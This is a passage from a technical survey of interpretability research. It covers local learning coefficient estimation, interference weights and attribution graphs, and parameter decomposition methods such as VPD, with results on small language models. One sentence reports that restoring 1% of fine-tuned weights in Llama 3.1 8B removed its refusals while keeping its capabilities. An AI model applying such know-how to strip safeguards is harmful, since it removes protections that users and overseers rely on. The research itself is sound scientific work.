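Bad settings can also make the sampler fail. If the gradient term is too large, the estimates explode. If the steps are too small, the estimates don't settle, and if γ is too small, the sampler moves to a different solution with lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier in training. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that plain SGLD can give plausible but wrong values without any obvious sign of failure. A version that adapts the step size for each weight gave steadier curves for attention heads and failed visibly when the steps were too large.

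One way to choose settings is to test them on deep linear networks, whose true λ is known, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) does. This check isn't possible on transformers, because their true λ is unknown. Wang and colleagues accept that their λ estimates may be inaccurate and rely only on the order being right, for example on one head having a higher λ than another.

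### A test against a known circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked this kind of measurement against a circuit found by other methods. They studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets, which it does correctly about 60% of the time. They used ablation, patching and probes to identify a circuit of 26 components out of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers. They then measured the loss around each component at all 154 checkpoints, using only disturbances small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

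At the end of training, a component's estimated λ predicted its importance fairly well. The rank correlation between estimated λ and the effect of ablating the component was 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit.

The results over training were weaker. Changes in average curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises, had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's ablation effect. But these changes correlated almost as well (0.50) with the median ablation effect across the whole model, so a shared trend accounts for much of the agreement.

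A count of constrained directions, which is closer to what λ is meant to measure, was more specific to each component. Changes in this count correlated at 0.47 with changes in ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which raises the curvature but not the count. An existing circuit can therefore become much more important with little change in λ.

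The count also kept rising with the inverse temperature, without leveling off, because the directions ranged continuously from steep to flat. Departures from a quadratic loss typically changed the estimate by only about 0.03%, so the difference between losses like w² and w⁴, a main reason for using λ instead of curvature, hardly mattered in this test.

Standard SGLD settings gave different results because they moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When γ was large enough to prevent this, the estimate depended on little besides γ itself. Yet the standard estimate, unlike any of the local measures, tracked the model learning to represent the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The standard estimate may be a useful signal in large models, but the theory of small disturbances does not explain why.

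Measuring the loss around one head at a time can miss redundancy, just as ablating one head at a time can. The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer can partly replace one another, so ablating all of them together does far more damage than the individual ablations suggest. Over training, the sum of the heads' curvatures tracked the effects of ablating them individually, but not the effect of ablating them together.

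## Interference weights: why large weights can mislead

Ji and colleagues measured the loss around whole heads and MLP layers, but reading an algorithm from the weights requires knowing what individual connections do. In a model with superposition, some of the largest connections between features are useless or even harmful. Researchers call these interference weights, and they can mislead anyone who takes the obvious first step of listing the connections and looking at the largest.

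### How a bottleneck creates unneeded connections

The virtual weight between two units is the dot product of the vector the first writes to the residual stream and the vector the second reads from it. Every unit therefore has a virtual weight to every later unit, whether or not that connection is useful.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are units using it. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The units' vectors therefore have to overlap, and the overlaps appear as extra connections.

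Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and three sources should each activate one target. The sources write the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3). The targets read along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). The table shows all nine virtual weights.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Source 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Source 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

The model works because each source affects its own target most. But the weights of 0.8 connect unrelated units, and they are larger than the intended weight of 0.48. Someone who kept only weights above 0.5 would keep both unneeded connections and lose a needed one.

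Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) named this effect weight superposition. If the sources of two connections have directions u₁ and u₂, and their targets have directions v₁ and v₂, the interference between the connections depends on

(u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂)

If both dot products are 0.5, the connections overlap by 0.25. Interference remains even if researchers have identified the right features, because the features still have to share the residual stream.

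### From a toy model to unused connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, returned to the small networks that first demonstrated superposition. They treated WᵀW, the matrix that compresses and then recovers the features, as a table of virtual weights for a circuit that copies each feature to itself. Such a circuit needs only the diagonal weights. They trained two networks from different seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The copying weights were clearly positive in both, but the off-diagonal interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

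They then trained a network on a more complicated function, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. This time the needed weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, as they seemed to in real language models.

The note defines interference in two ways. The first is the difference between the weight a model has and the weight it would ideally have without the bottleneck. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Later work on a trained transformer uses the second definition, which doesn't require knowing the ideal weights.

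Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had already found signs of interference in an 18-layer research model. They sampled 1,000 features and checked, over about 150 million tokens, whether the features at the two ends of each connection were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together, so those weights probably had no effect on that text.

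This is suggestive but not conclusive, since rarer text might use some of these connections. A large negative weight can also be useful by keeping its target inactive.

### Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time

According to Olah and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph shows how features affect each other and the output on a single prompt.

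To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt. The contribution of source s to target t becomes

A(s → t) = a_s w(s → t)

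where a_s is the source's activation and w includes both the virtual weight and any routes through attention heads. An inactive source contributes nothing, however large its weights are. In the example with three sources, if only source 3 is active, the two misleading weights of 0.8 disappear from the graph.

Only about a hundred features are active on a typical token. Pruning then usually removes 90% of the graph's nodes, and the smaller graph explains only 20% less of the behaviour and can be quite readable. For example, when a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph connects "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and connects those features to the answer.

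The main drawback is that the explanation applies only to that prompt. Fixing the attention patterns also hides why a head attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the logit of "Sally", but not that the induction head attended there because "Aunt" came before it, which is the central step of the algorithm.

The transcoder also imitates the MLP layers imperfectly. In the 18-layer model, replacing those layers with the largest transcoder preserved the top prediction on only half of a set of test prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Graphs for individual prompts add the missing part back as error terms, but nobody can interpret them.

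Ameisen and colleagues also tried to make the global weights readable by taking into account which features occur together. Their measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERA(i → j) = V(i → j) × E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where V is the virtual weight, aᵢ and aⱼ are the two features' activations, and E is an average over text. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many more of the top connections made sense when ranked this way. But some tiny virtual weights became very important, so the ranking partly reflects which features occur together. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out, this makes the result depend on the dataset. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time.

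Restricting the domain worked better. Among features active on two-digit addition problems, most connections were interpretable. For example, features that respond to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed features for sums ending in 5. The resulting description covers many prompts, but only within one narrow task.

### Writing out every connection

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code. They wanted an example of interference in a trained transformer that they could connect to the model's performance. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so fixed matrix products describe its connections exactly. (Turner, Wu and Batson attribute the earlier finding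 of unused weights to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that experiment was on the 18-layer research model.)

Because neurons can be polysemantic, Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then multiplied the model's matrices to get a weight for every pair of units. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output | 21 million |
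| Input to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to output | 17 million |
| Input through a head to output | 84 million |
| Input through a head to feature | 84 million |
| Input to input, for attention scores | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's error, this expanded model gives exactly the same predictions as the original.

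The expansion adds no information. For example, 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 outputs have 16.8 million direct connections between them, but these all come from two matrices with a total of 2.1 million entries. Training therefore cannot set each connection separately, and improving one changes others.

### A large weight that never helps

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, predicting "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction: one directly from the current token and position, one through attention, and one through the MLP layer. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

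The largest direct weight from "IN" instead promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

This case is particularly clear because the weight runs from one token to another, with no learned dictionary involved, so a badly identified feature can't explain the odd connection. It probably arises from the shared stream, where "IN" has to write a vector that promotes plausible endings and "utions" happens to read along a similar direction. The other paths usually lower the score of "utions" enough that the error does little damage.

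### Measuring whether a weight matters and whether it helps

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output, and helpfulness is how much it improves the loss.

Effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of those contributions, weighted by the model's output probabilities p. A weight that adds the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it has zero variance and zero effectiveness. The estimate comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes.

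For a weight w that feeds only logit j, the formula simplifies to

½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the source's activation. Suppose a token occurs 1% of the time and has two output weights. The first is 1 and promotes a word with a probability of 0.3, so its effectiveness is 0.5 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.21, or about 0.001. The second is 2 but promotes a word with a probability of 0.0001, so its effectiveness is only 0.000002. The larger weight has about 500 times less effect.

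Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated. For the same kind of weight, it is

E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j = t)]

where t is the token that actually comes next, and 1(j = t) is one if that token is j and zero otherwise. For the first weight in the example, ablation raises the loss by 0.79 nats when the promoted word comes next and lowers it by 0.21 nats when it doesn't. The weight is therefore helpful only if the word follows more than 21% of the time. A weight that promotes a word that never follows, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", must be harmful.

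Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether a weight helps or hurts overall. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every weight using 537 million tokens. Computing helpfulness takes a lot of compute for weights that affect features or attention, so they measured it on random samples, using a billion tokens.

### Size is a poor guide to importance

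The "utions" weight had about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked these weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first, "E" came second, and the others near the top were also plausible endings in capitals.

The model had both helpful and harmful weights at every size. For "IN", the median weight was about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness was 10,000 times lower than the highest. Looking only at size therefore misses most of the variation in what the weights do.

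Only some large weights are misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were very helpful. But a feature that responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved the weights to Arabic tokens down, though some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

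A feature that activates on newlines in computer code shows how large weights can suggest the wrong mechanism. Its largest positive inputs come directly from token positions, suggesting that it detects a token's position. However, position also reaches the feature through attention, and this input almost cancels the direct one. The most effective weights are negative ones from spaces and other whitespace tokens. These tokens and newlines receive similar input through attention, but the negative weights keep the feature inactive on everything except newlines.

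In a sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model, the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, moderately effective ones were either helpful or harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the top helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. That makes sense, since training puts strong pressure on weights that do serious damage and little on harmful weights that barely affect the output.

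Effectiveness is therefore useful for finding important connections, but a moderately effective weight could be either part of a circuit or interference. Like the curvature measures that Ji and colleagues tested, effectiveness is a quadratic approximation, and it scores each weight separately.

### Too many helpful weights

If most of the 331 million weights were interference, removing them could leave a model small enough to read. Turner and colleagues tested this by removing weights, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on new text.

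| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

The original loss was 3.38 nats, so even the last rise is small. Removing weights by size did much worse. But 50 million weights is still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original had, substantially reduced performance.

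A better score might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of these averages are close to zero and could be noise, but weights with statistically significant helpfulness still made up tens of percent of the sample. Keeping every such weight in the model, which has only one layer, would leave tens of millions to interpret.

Interference also does fairly little harm in total. In the same sample, the harmful weights' combined effect on the loss was only 8% as large as that of the helpful weights. The expanded model is hard to read mostly because it has so many nearly irrelevant or slightly useful connections.

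But a short description doesn't have to keep every slightly useful weight. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, while reaching 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. Even 8 million is nearly three times the original parameter count. The estimate also adds up effects measured one weight at a time, and removing many weights together could have a different effect.

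*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accounts for such combined effects. It ranks components by repeatedly choosing a random number of them to keep, disturbing the others, and adjusting the ranking so that the behaviour survives. When the method was applied to the changes that fine-tuning made to Llama 3.1 8B, restoring 1% of the weights to their original values removed the model's refusals while maintaining its capabilities. So a single behaviour can depend on a small share of the weights, even if describing everything the model does requires many more.

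### Whether another set of units would be simpler

Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary for a readable global description but not sufficient. They think the main problem is the choice of units. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that begin a word can follow any of 1,000 tokens that end one. Writing this rule in terms of tokens takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one intermediate unit for "the word has ended", it takes only 2,000.

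They don't know whether such units exist for most of what the model has learned. Their transcoder contains some polysemantic features, and the four heads are probably polysemantic too, so better tools might reduce the number of weights. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so a fully trained model might have a different amount of interference.

Even a successful simplification would leave out interference weights, which are real connections. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. A connection that never matters on ordinary text could matter on an input built to activate it. Olah and colleagues think interference can probably be ignored when studying a model's alignment, but say they are not fully convinced.

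In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models completely towards research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months.

Other researchers look for better units by splitting up the weights themselves. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the resulting parts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that nobody has yet tested whether this approach separates interference from intended connections in a case where the right answer is known.

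## Parameter decomposition: splitting a language model's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition writes a trained network's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. Unlike a transcoder's units, these parts add up to the original weights, so researchers can run or edit any selection of them as a version of the original model.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to decompose a small language model this way, including its attention layers. Many of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

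### Rank-one parts and causal importance

VPD splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how much of the direction v_c is in its input and outputs that amount of the direction u_c. Δ is the part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out.

A singular value decomposition never uses more rank-one pieces than the matrix has dimensions. VPD can use more, which is necessary if the model's mechanisms are in superposition. VPD also chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's final predictions, which a singular value decomposition doesn't take into account.

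Each subcomponent has a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 at every token position. At 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent there should not change the model's predictions, while at 1 the subcomponent has to stay. A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts these values from the model's activations.

To test the predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

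m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

Here r_c can be any number from 0 to 1, so the mask can range from g_c to 1. For example, if g_c is 0.6, the mask can be anything from 0.6 to 1, and if g_c is 1, the mask is always 1. Δ always has an importance of 0. The masked model should make nearly the same predictions as the original for every choice of r.

### Why "any combination" is a strict test

Suppose on some input, part A adds 5 to a logit and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all unimportant parts at once could count both as unimportant. But removing only A lowers the logit by 5, and removing only B raises it by 5. VPD's test includes these cases, so VPD has to mark both parts as important.

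The example also shows why the choice of masks matters. If both parts have an importance of 0, the masked contribution is 5r_A − 5r_B. With random masks, its average size is about 1.7. An adversarial search for the most damaging masks would set one mask to 1 and the other to 0, which gives the maximum error of 5.

The strict test also guards against feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Suppose a decomposition splits a weight of 2 into parts of 2, 2 and −2, and marks the first as important only on English text, the second only on code, and the third never. Keeping only the important part gives the right weight on both kinds of text. But on English text the masks can also switch on the second part, which makes the weight 4, or the third, which makes it 0, so the decomposition fails the test. In the extreme case, a decomposition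 could have a separate part for every training example, which would reproduce every output without revealing anything about how the model works.

If the test holds, researchers can also combine explanations of separate inputs, because the parts that account for one prompt and the parts that account for another should together account for both. In principle, they could start with single prompts and build up to a description of the whole model, which is difficult with transcoder-based attribution graphs.

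### The five loss terms

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

1. **Adversarial reconstruction** is the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, with r set by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible.
2. **Stochastic reconstruction** is the same divergence with random values of r.
3. **Importance minimality** is the sum of g_c^p over all subcomponents, averaged over token positions. It keeps the number of important subcomponents small.
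4. **Frequency minimality** multiplies each g_c^p by log₂(1 + S_c), where S_c is the sum of g_c^p over the whole batch. It penalises subcomponents that are important often.
5. **The Δ penalty** is the average squared entry of Δ, which keeps the leftover part small.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the third term when p is 2 but about 0.4 when p is 0.4, so the term gradually gets closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

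The fourth term is there because a single rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in subcomponents that did one job when their input pointed along v_c and another when it pointed the opposite way. Suppose such a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on 100 tokens in a batch. Splitting it into two that each have an importance of 1 on 50 of those tokens leaves the third term unchanged, but lowers the sum in the fourth from 100 × log₂ 101 (about 666) to 100 × log₂ 51 (about 567). The researchers say they are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

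### From toy networks to a language model

VPD is the third version of the approach.

| Method | Introduced | Each part | How it chooses the parts an input needs | What researchers decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (APD) | January 2025 | A vector as large as the whole network | Gradient estimates of each part's influence | Toy networks |
| Stochastic (SPD) | June 2025 | A rank-one matrix | Learned importance, tested with random masks | Harder toy networks and parts of larger models |
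| Adversarial (VPD) | May 2026 | A rank-one matrix | Learned importance, tested with random and adversarial masks | A four-layer language model |

APD mostly recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including networks that performed more computations than they had neurons. But it needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together. Each part also took as much memory as the network itself, so APD could not be used on large models.

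SPD made the parts much smaller and replaced the gradient estimates with learned importances. Other researchers used it to find induction heads in a toy transformer and to decompose one layer of GPT-2 small. But when Bushnaq and colleagues tried random masks alone on language models, an adversarial search could find masks that did far more damage than random ones. VPD added the adversarial and frequency terms.

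### How well the parts reproduce the model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on part of the Pile. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, but not its embeddings. They allotted 38,912 subcomponents to these matrices, of which 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 were important at each token position, or between eight and nine per matrix. By comparison, a singular value decomposition of one of these matrices could have up to 768 pieces.

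The table shows the loss under different masks, without Δ. The last column shows what share of its pretraining the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
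| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

So the roughly 205 important subcomponents perform about as well as the model did 12% of the way through its training. The figure for the GPT-4 sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier was about 10%, although that autoencoder replaced only one layer. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the last column depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

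Adversarial masks do much more damage, and the damage grows the longer the search runs.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Uniform guessing would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so by 160 steps the masked model is worse than uniform guessing. Since the search can only weaken subcomponents that the decomposition does not mark as fully important, some of these subcomponents clearly can matter in certain combinations.

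### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders and compared the rise in loss with VPD's. When they trained each method in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, per MLP layer or by total parameters.

But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce activations within each layer. VPD no longer had a consistent advantage when the transcoders were also trained on the final predictions. Results then depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss. For transcoders, it uses the lowest value reported with matching training and test inputs.

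| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders matched or beat VPD under the conditions they were trained on, but did much worse under the other conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating each MLP layer.

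To test how easy the units were to interpret, a language model was given several examples that activated a unit and one that didn't, and had to pick out the one that didn't. It did about as well with VPD subcomponents as with normally trained transcoder units, as long as the test ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD also showed little sign of feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the 9,972 above). The number of transcoder units in use rose almost in proportion to the dictionary size. Of the units in a small per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

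The 2.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD subcomponents from different runs don't resemble each other much anyway. Across random seeds, the average similarity between a subcomponent's output direction and its best match was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.81 for normally trained per-layer transcoders and 0.44 for transcoders trained on the final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, much as Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in one small network. If so, a subcomponent may be useful in one description without being the only correct unit.

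### Attention spread across heads

An attention layer can divide one computation among several heads, though studies of attention usually treat the head as the basic unit. VPD can detect these divided computations because it decomposes the query, key, value and output matrices of a whole layer, which allows a subcomponent to span all the heads.

In the model's second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Most other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, though less strongly. To find out what these heads share, Bushnaq and colleagues split each head's attention scores into contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents:

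score_h(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_d (v_cᵀ xᵢ) (u_c,hᵀ R_τ u_d,h) (v_dᵀ xⱼ)

Here c is a query subcomponent, d is a key subcomponent, and u_c,h is the part of u_c that belongs to head h. R_τ is the rotation that rotary position embeddings apply when the two tokens are τ positions apart. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so it can be computed separately for each distance. This avoids the problem that rotary embeddings cause for composition scores.

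In one pair, the query subcomponent was important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. The middle factor was large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly. Ablating other query subcomponents made no visible difference. So the "previous-token head" is probably only the clearest part of a computation that most of the layer performs.

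The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar boundary tokens. In most heads, this pair directs attention to those tokens, at distances that vary by head. The heads therefore share computations, and a single head takes part in more than one.

The heads may cooperate because each can copy only a limited amount of information. Those that attend to recent tokens mostly seem to copy different information from one another, which would let the layer carry forward more than a single head could. But the evidence for this is weak, because the overlap between what the heads copy was close to what random matrices would produce.

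A third case shows how causal importance differs from activation. One query subcomponent activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but is usually causally important only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". It has an effect only when an earlier token activates a matching key subcomponent. One head does most of this computation and a second does a smaller share, so not every computation in the layer is spread across many heads.

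### One prediction, with six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To trace this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues optimised the importances again for this one prompt, keeping only the subcomponents that the prediction needed. They then estimated the direct influence of each subcomponent s on each later subcomponent t:

influence(s → t) = (∂a_t/∂a_s) a_s g_s

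Here a_s and a_t are the two activations, and the derivative excludes routes through other subcomponents. The resulting attribution graph has 150 subcomponents. Its two strongest routes are easy to follow:

- From "princess", subcomponents in the first MLP layer activate a value subcomponent in the last attention layer, which carries information about gender to the position of "lost". Ablating the output subcomponent at the end of this route changes the model's top prediction to "his".
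- From "lost", subcomponents that respond to verbs activate one in the third MLP layer that helps predict an object pronoun.

When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search without random or adversarial masks, it kept only six subcomponents, which were almost exactly the main ones on these two routes. The table shows the probability each graph assigned to "her".

| Graph | Using its importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
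|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the model that would predict something else. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same weakness, because most search methods do not use adversarial masks. This is plausible, but they showed it only on their own graphs.

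Even the larger graph doesn't reproduce the model's uncertainty. It raises the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000 because the search optimised for that word, not for the model's full set of predictions. An attribution graph also shows only how strongly one part influences another, not the function that connects them. Parts that feed the same neurons combine in complicated ways, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study. Early measurements suggest that most pairs interact weakly, though the second MLP layer had many strong interactions and may not have decomposed well.

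A related prompt about a prince gave a graph of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess graph. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six most essential subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". They suggest the model may default to male pronouns unless something signals otherwise.

### Editing an emoticon

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, using a subcomponent in the third MLP layer that is active almost only on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with the unembedding direction for the letter "o", scaled by a chosen factor. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o", while its behavior on colons in other contexts stayed mostly the same.

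They compared this manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on text close to emoticons, but more on the rest of the dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the edit on both.

The edit shows that Bushnaq and colleagues understood the subcomponent's role well enough to change it deliberately, but they chose this case because it looked easy. The LoRA comparison also depended on the decomposition, because they had used it to find the training examples. They see manual editing as most promising where such examples are hard to collect.

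### Cost, robustness and sparsity

The decomposition took a lot of compute for such a small model. It trained on 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, and each step included a search for damaging masks. The importance network's dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has.

VPD also needs tuning, and Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually have to change for a new model. Setting the weight on the importance term too high makes reconstruction poor, while setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active. Researchers can check the result against known mechanisms in toy networks, but not in a language model.

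It is also unclear how robust a decomposition should be to adversarial masks. Requiring complete robustness would rule out some good decompositions. Suppose a model contains 100 circuits that an input doesn't use, and because of superposition, half of them add 0.1 to a logit and half subtract 0.1, so their effects cancel. An adversarial search could remove only the 50 that subtract and raise the logit by 5, although none of the circuits matters much by itself.

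VPD reduces this problem in its evaluations by using the same r for each subcomponent throughout a batch, so the search must find masks that do damage on many inputs. The collapse after 160 steps occurred despite this restriction, so it probably reflects real faults in the decomposition as well as interference. Bushnaq and colleagues believe much greater robustness is possible, but have no firm rule for how much is enough. They suggest asking whether the decomposition holds up under the ablations someone would want to perform. That test is reasonable for editing a model, but it doesn't settle whether explanations of single prompts will combine into an accurate description of the whole model.

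When the work came out, one reader raised a more basic objection. The method relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, and transformers may not be that sparse. The circuits that matter most for safety, such as any that support deception, might be active on a large share of tokens, especially after fine-tuning. The reader conceded that small transformers might still have complete sparse explanations, because the text they learn to predict can probably be explained in sparse terms.

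The results partly answer this objection. The two attention subcomponents that are important on nearly every token show that VPD can represent a mechanism in constant use. But the frequency term favours rarely used parts, so it could push the method to break up a common mechanism. Keeping only the important parts also raises the loss by 0.23 nats, so a sparse description captures much of what this model does but misses a significant part.

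### Decomposing only the part that matters

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. They presented the method in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

Ordinary parameter decomposition doesn't work well on a narrow set of inputs. Those inputs use only a few directions in activation space, so nothing determines how the parts behave in other directions, and removing a part can have unpredictable effects on other text. Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of text. On the chosen inputs, a small number of subcomponents must reproduce the model's predictions even when adversarial masks reduce Δ. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on, so it absorbs every mechanism that the chosen inputs don't use.

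Vigouroux and Sharkey first applied this method to three of the 100 features in a toy network. The method found the three correct mechanisms in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition.

They then targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. The targeted decomposition took about 7% of the compute of the full one and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made from these alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on each of the other languages tested. Removing individual subcomponents specific to CSS made predictions on CSS worse but left predictions on other languages unchanged.

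The strongest test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Python programmers usually import numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd", and the model had memorised both short names. The decomposition found 248 subcomponents for the two import prompts. Removing those specific to one library erased the model's memory of that library's short name, with almost no effect on other text.

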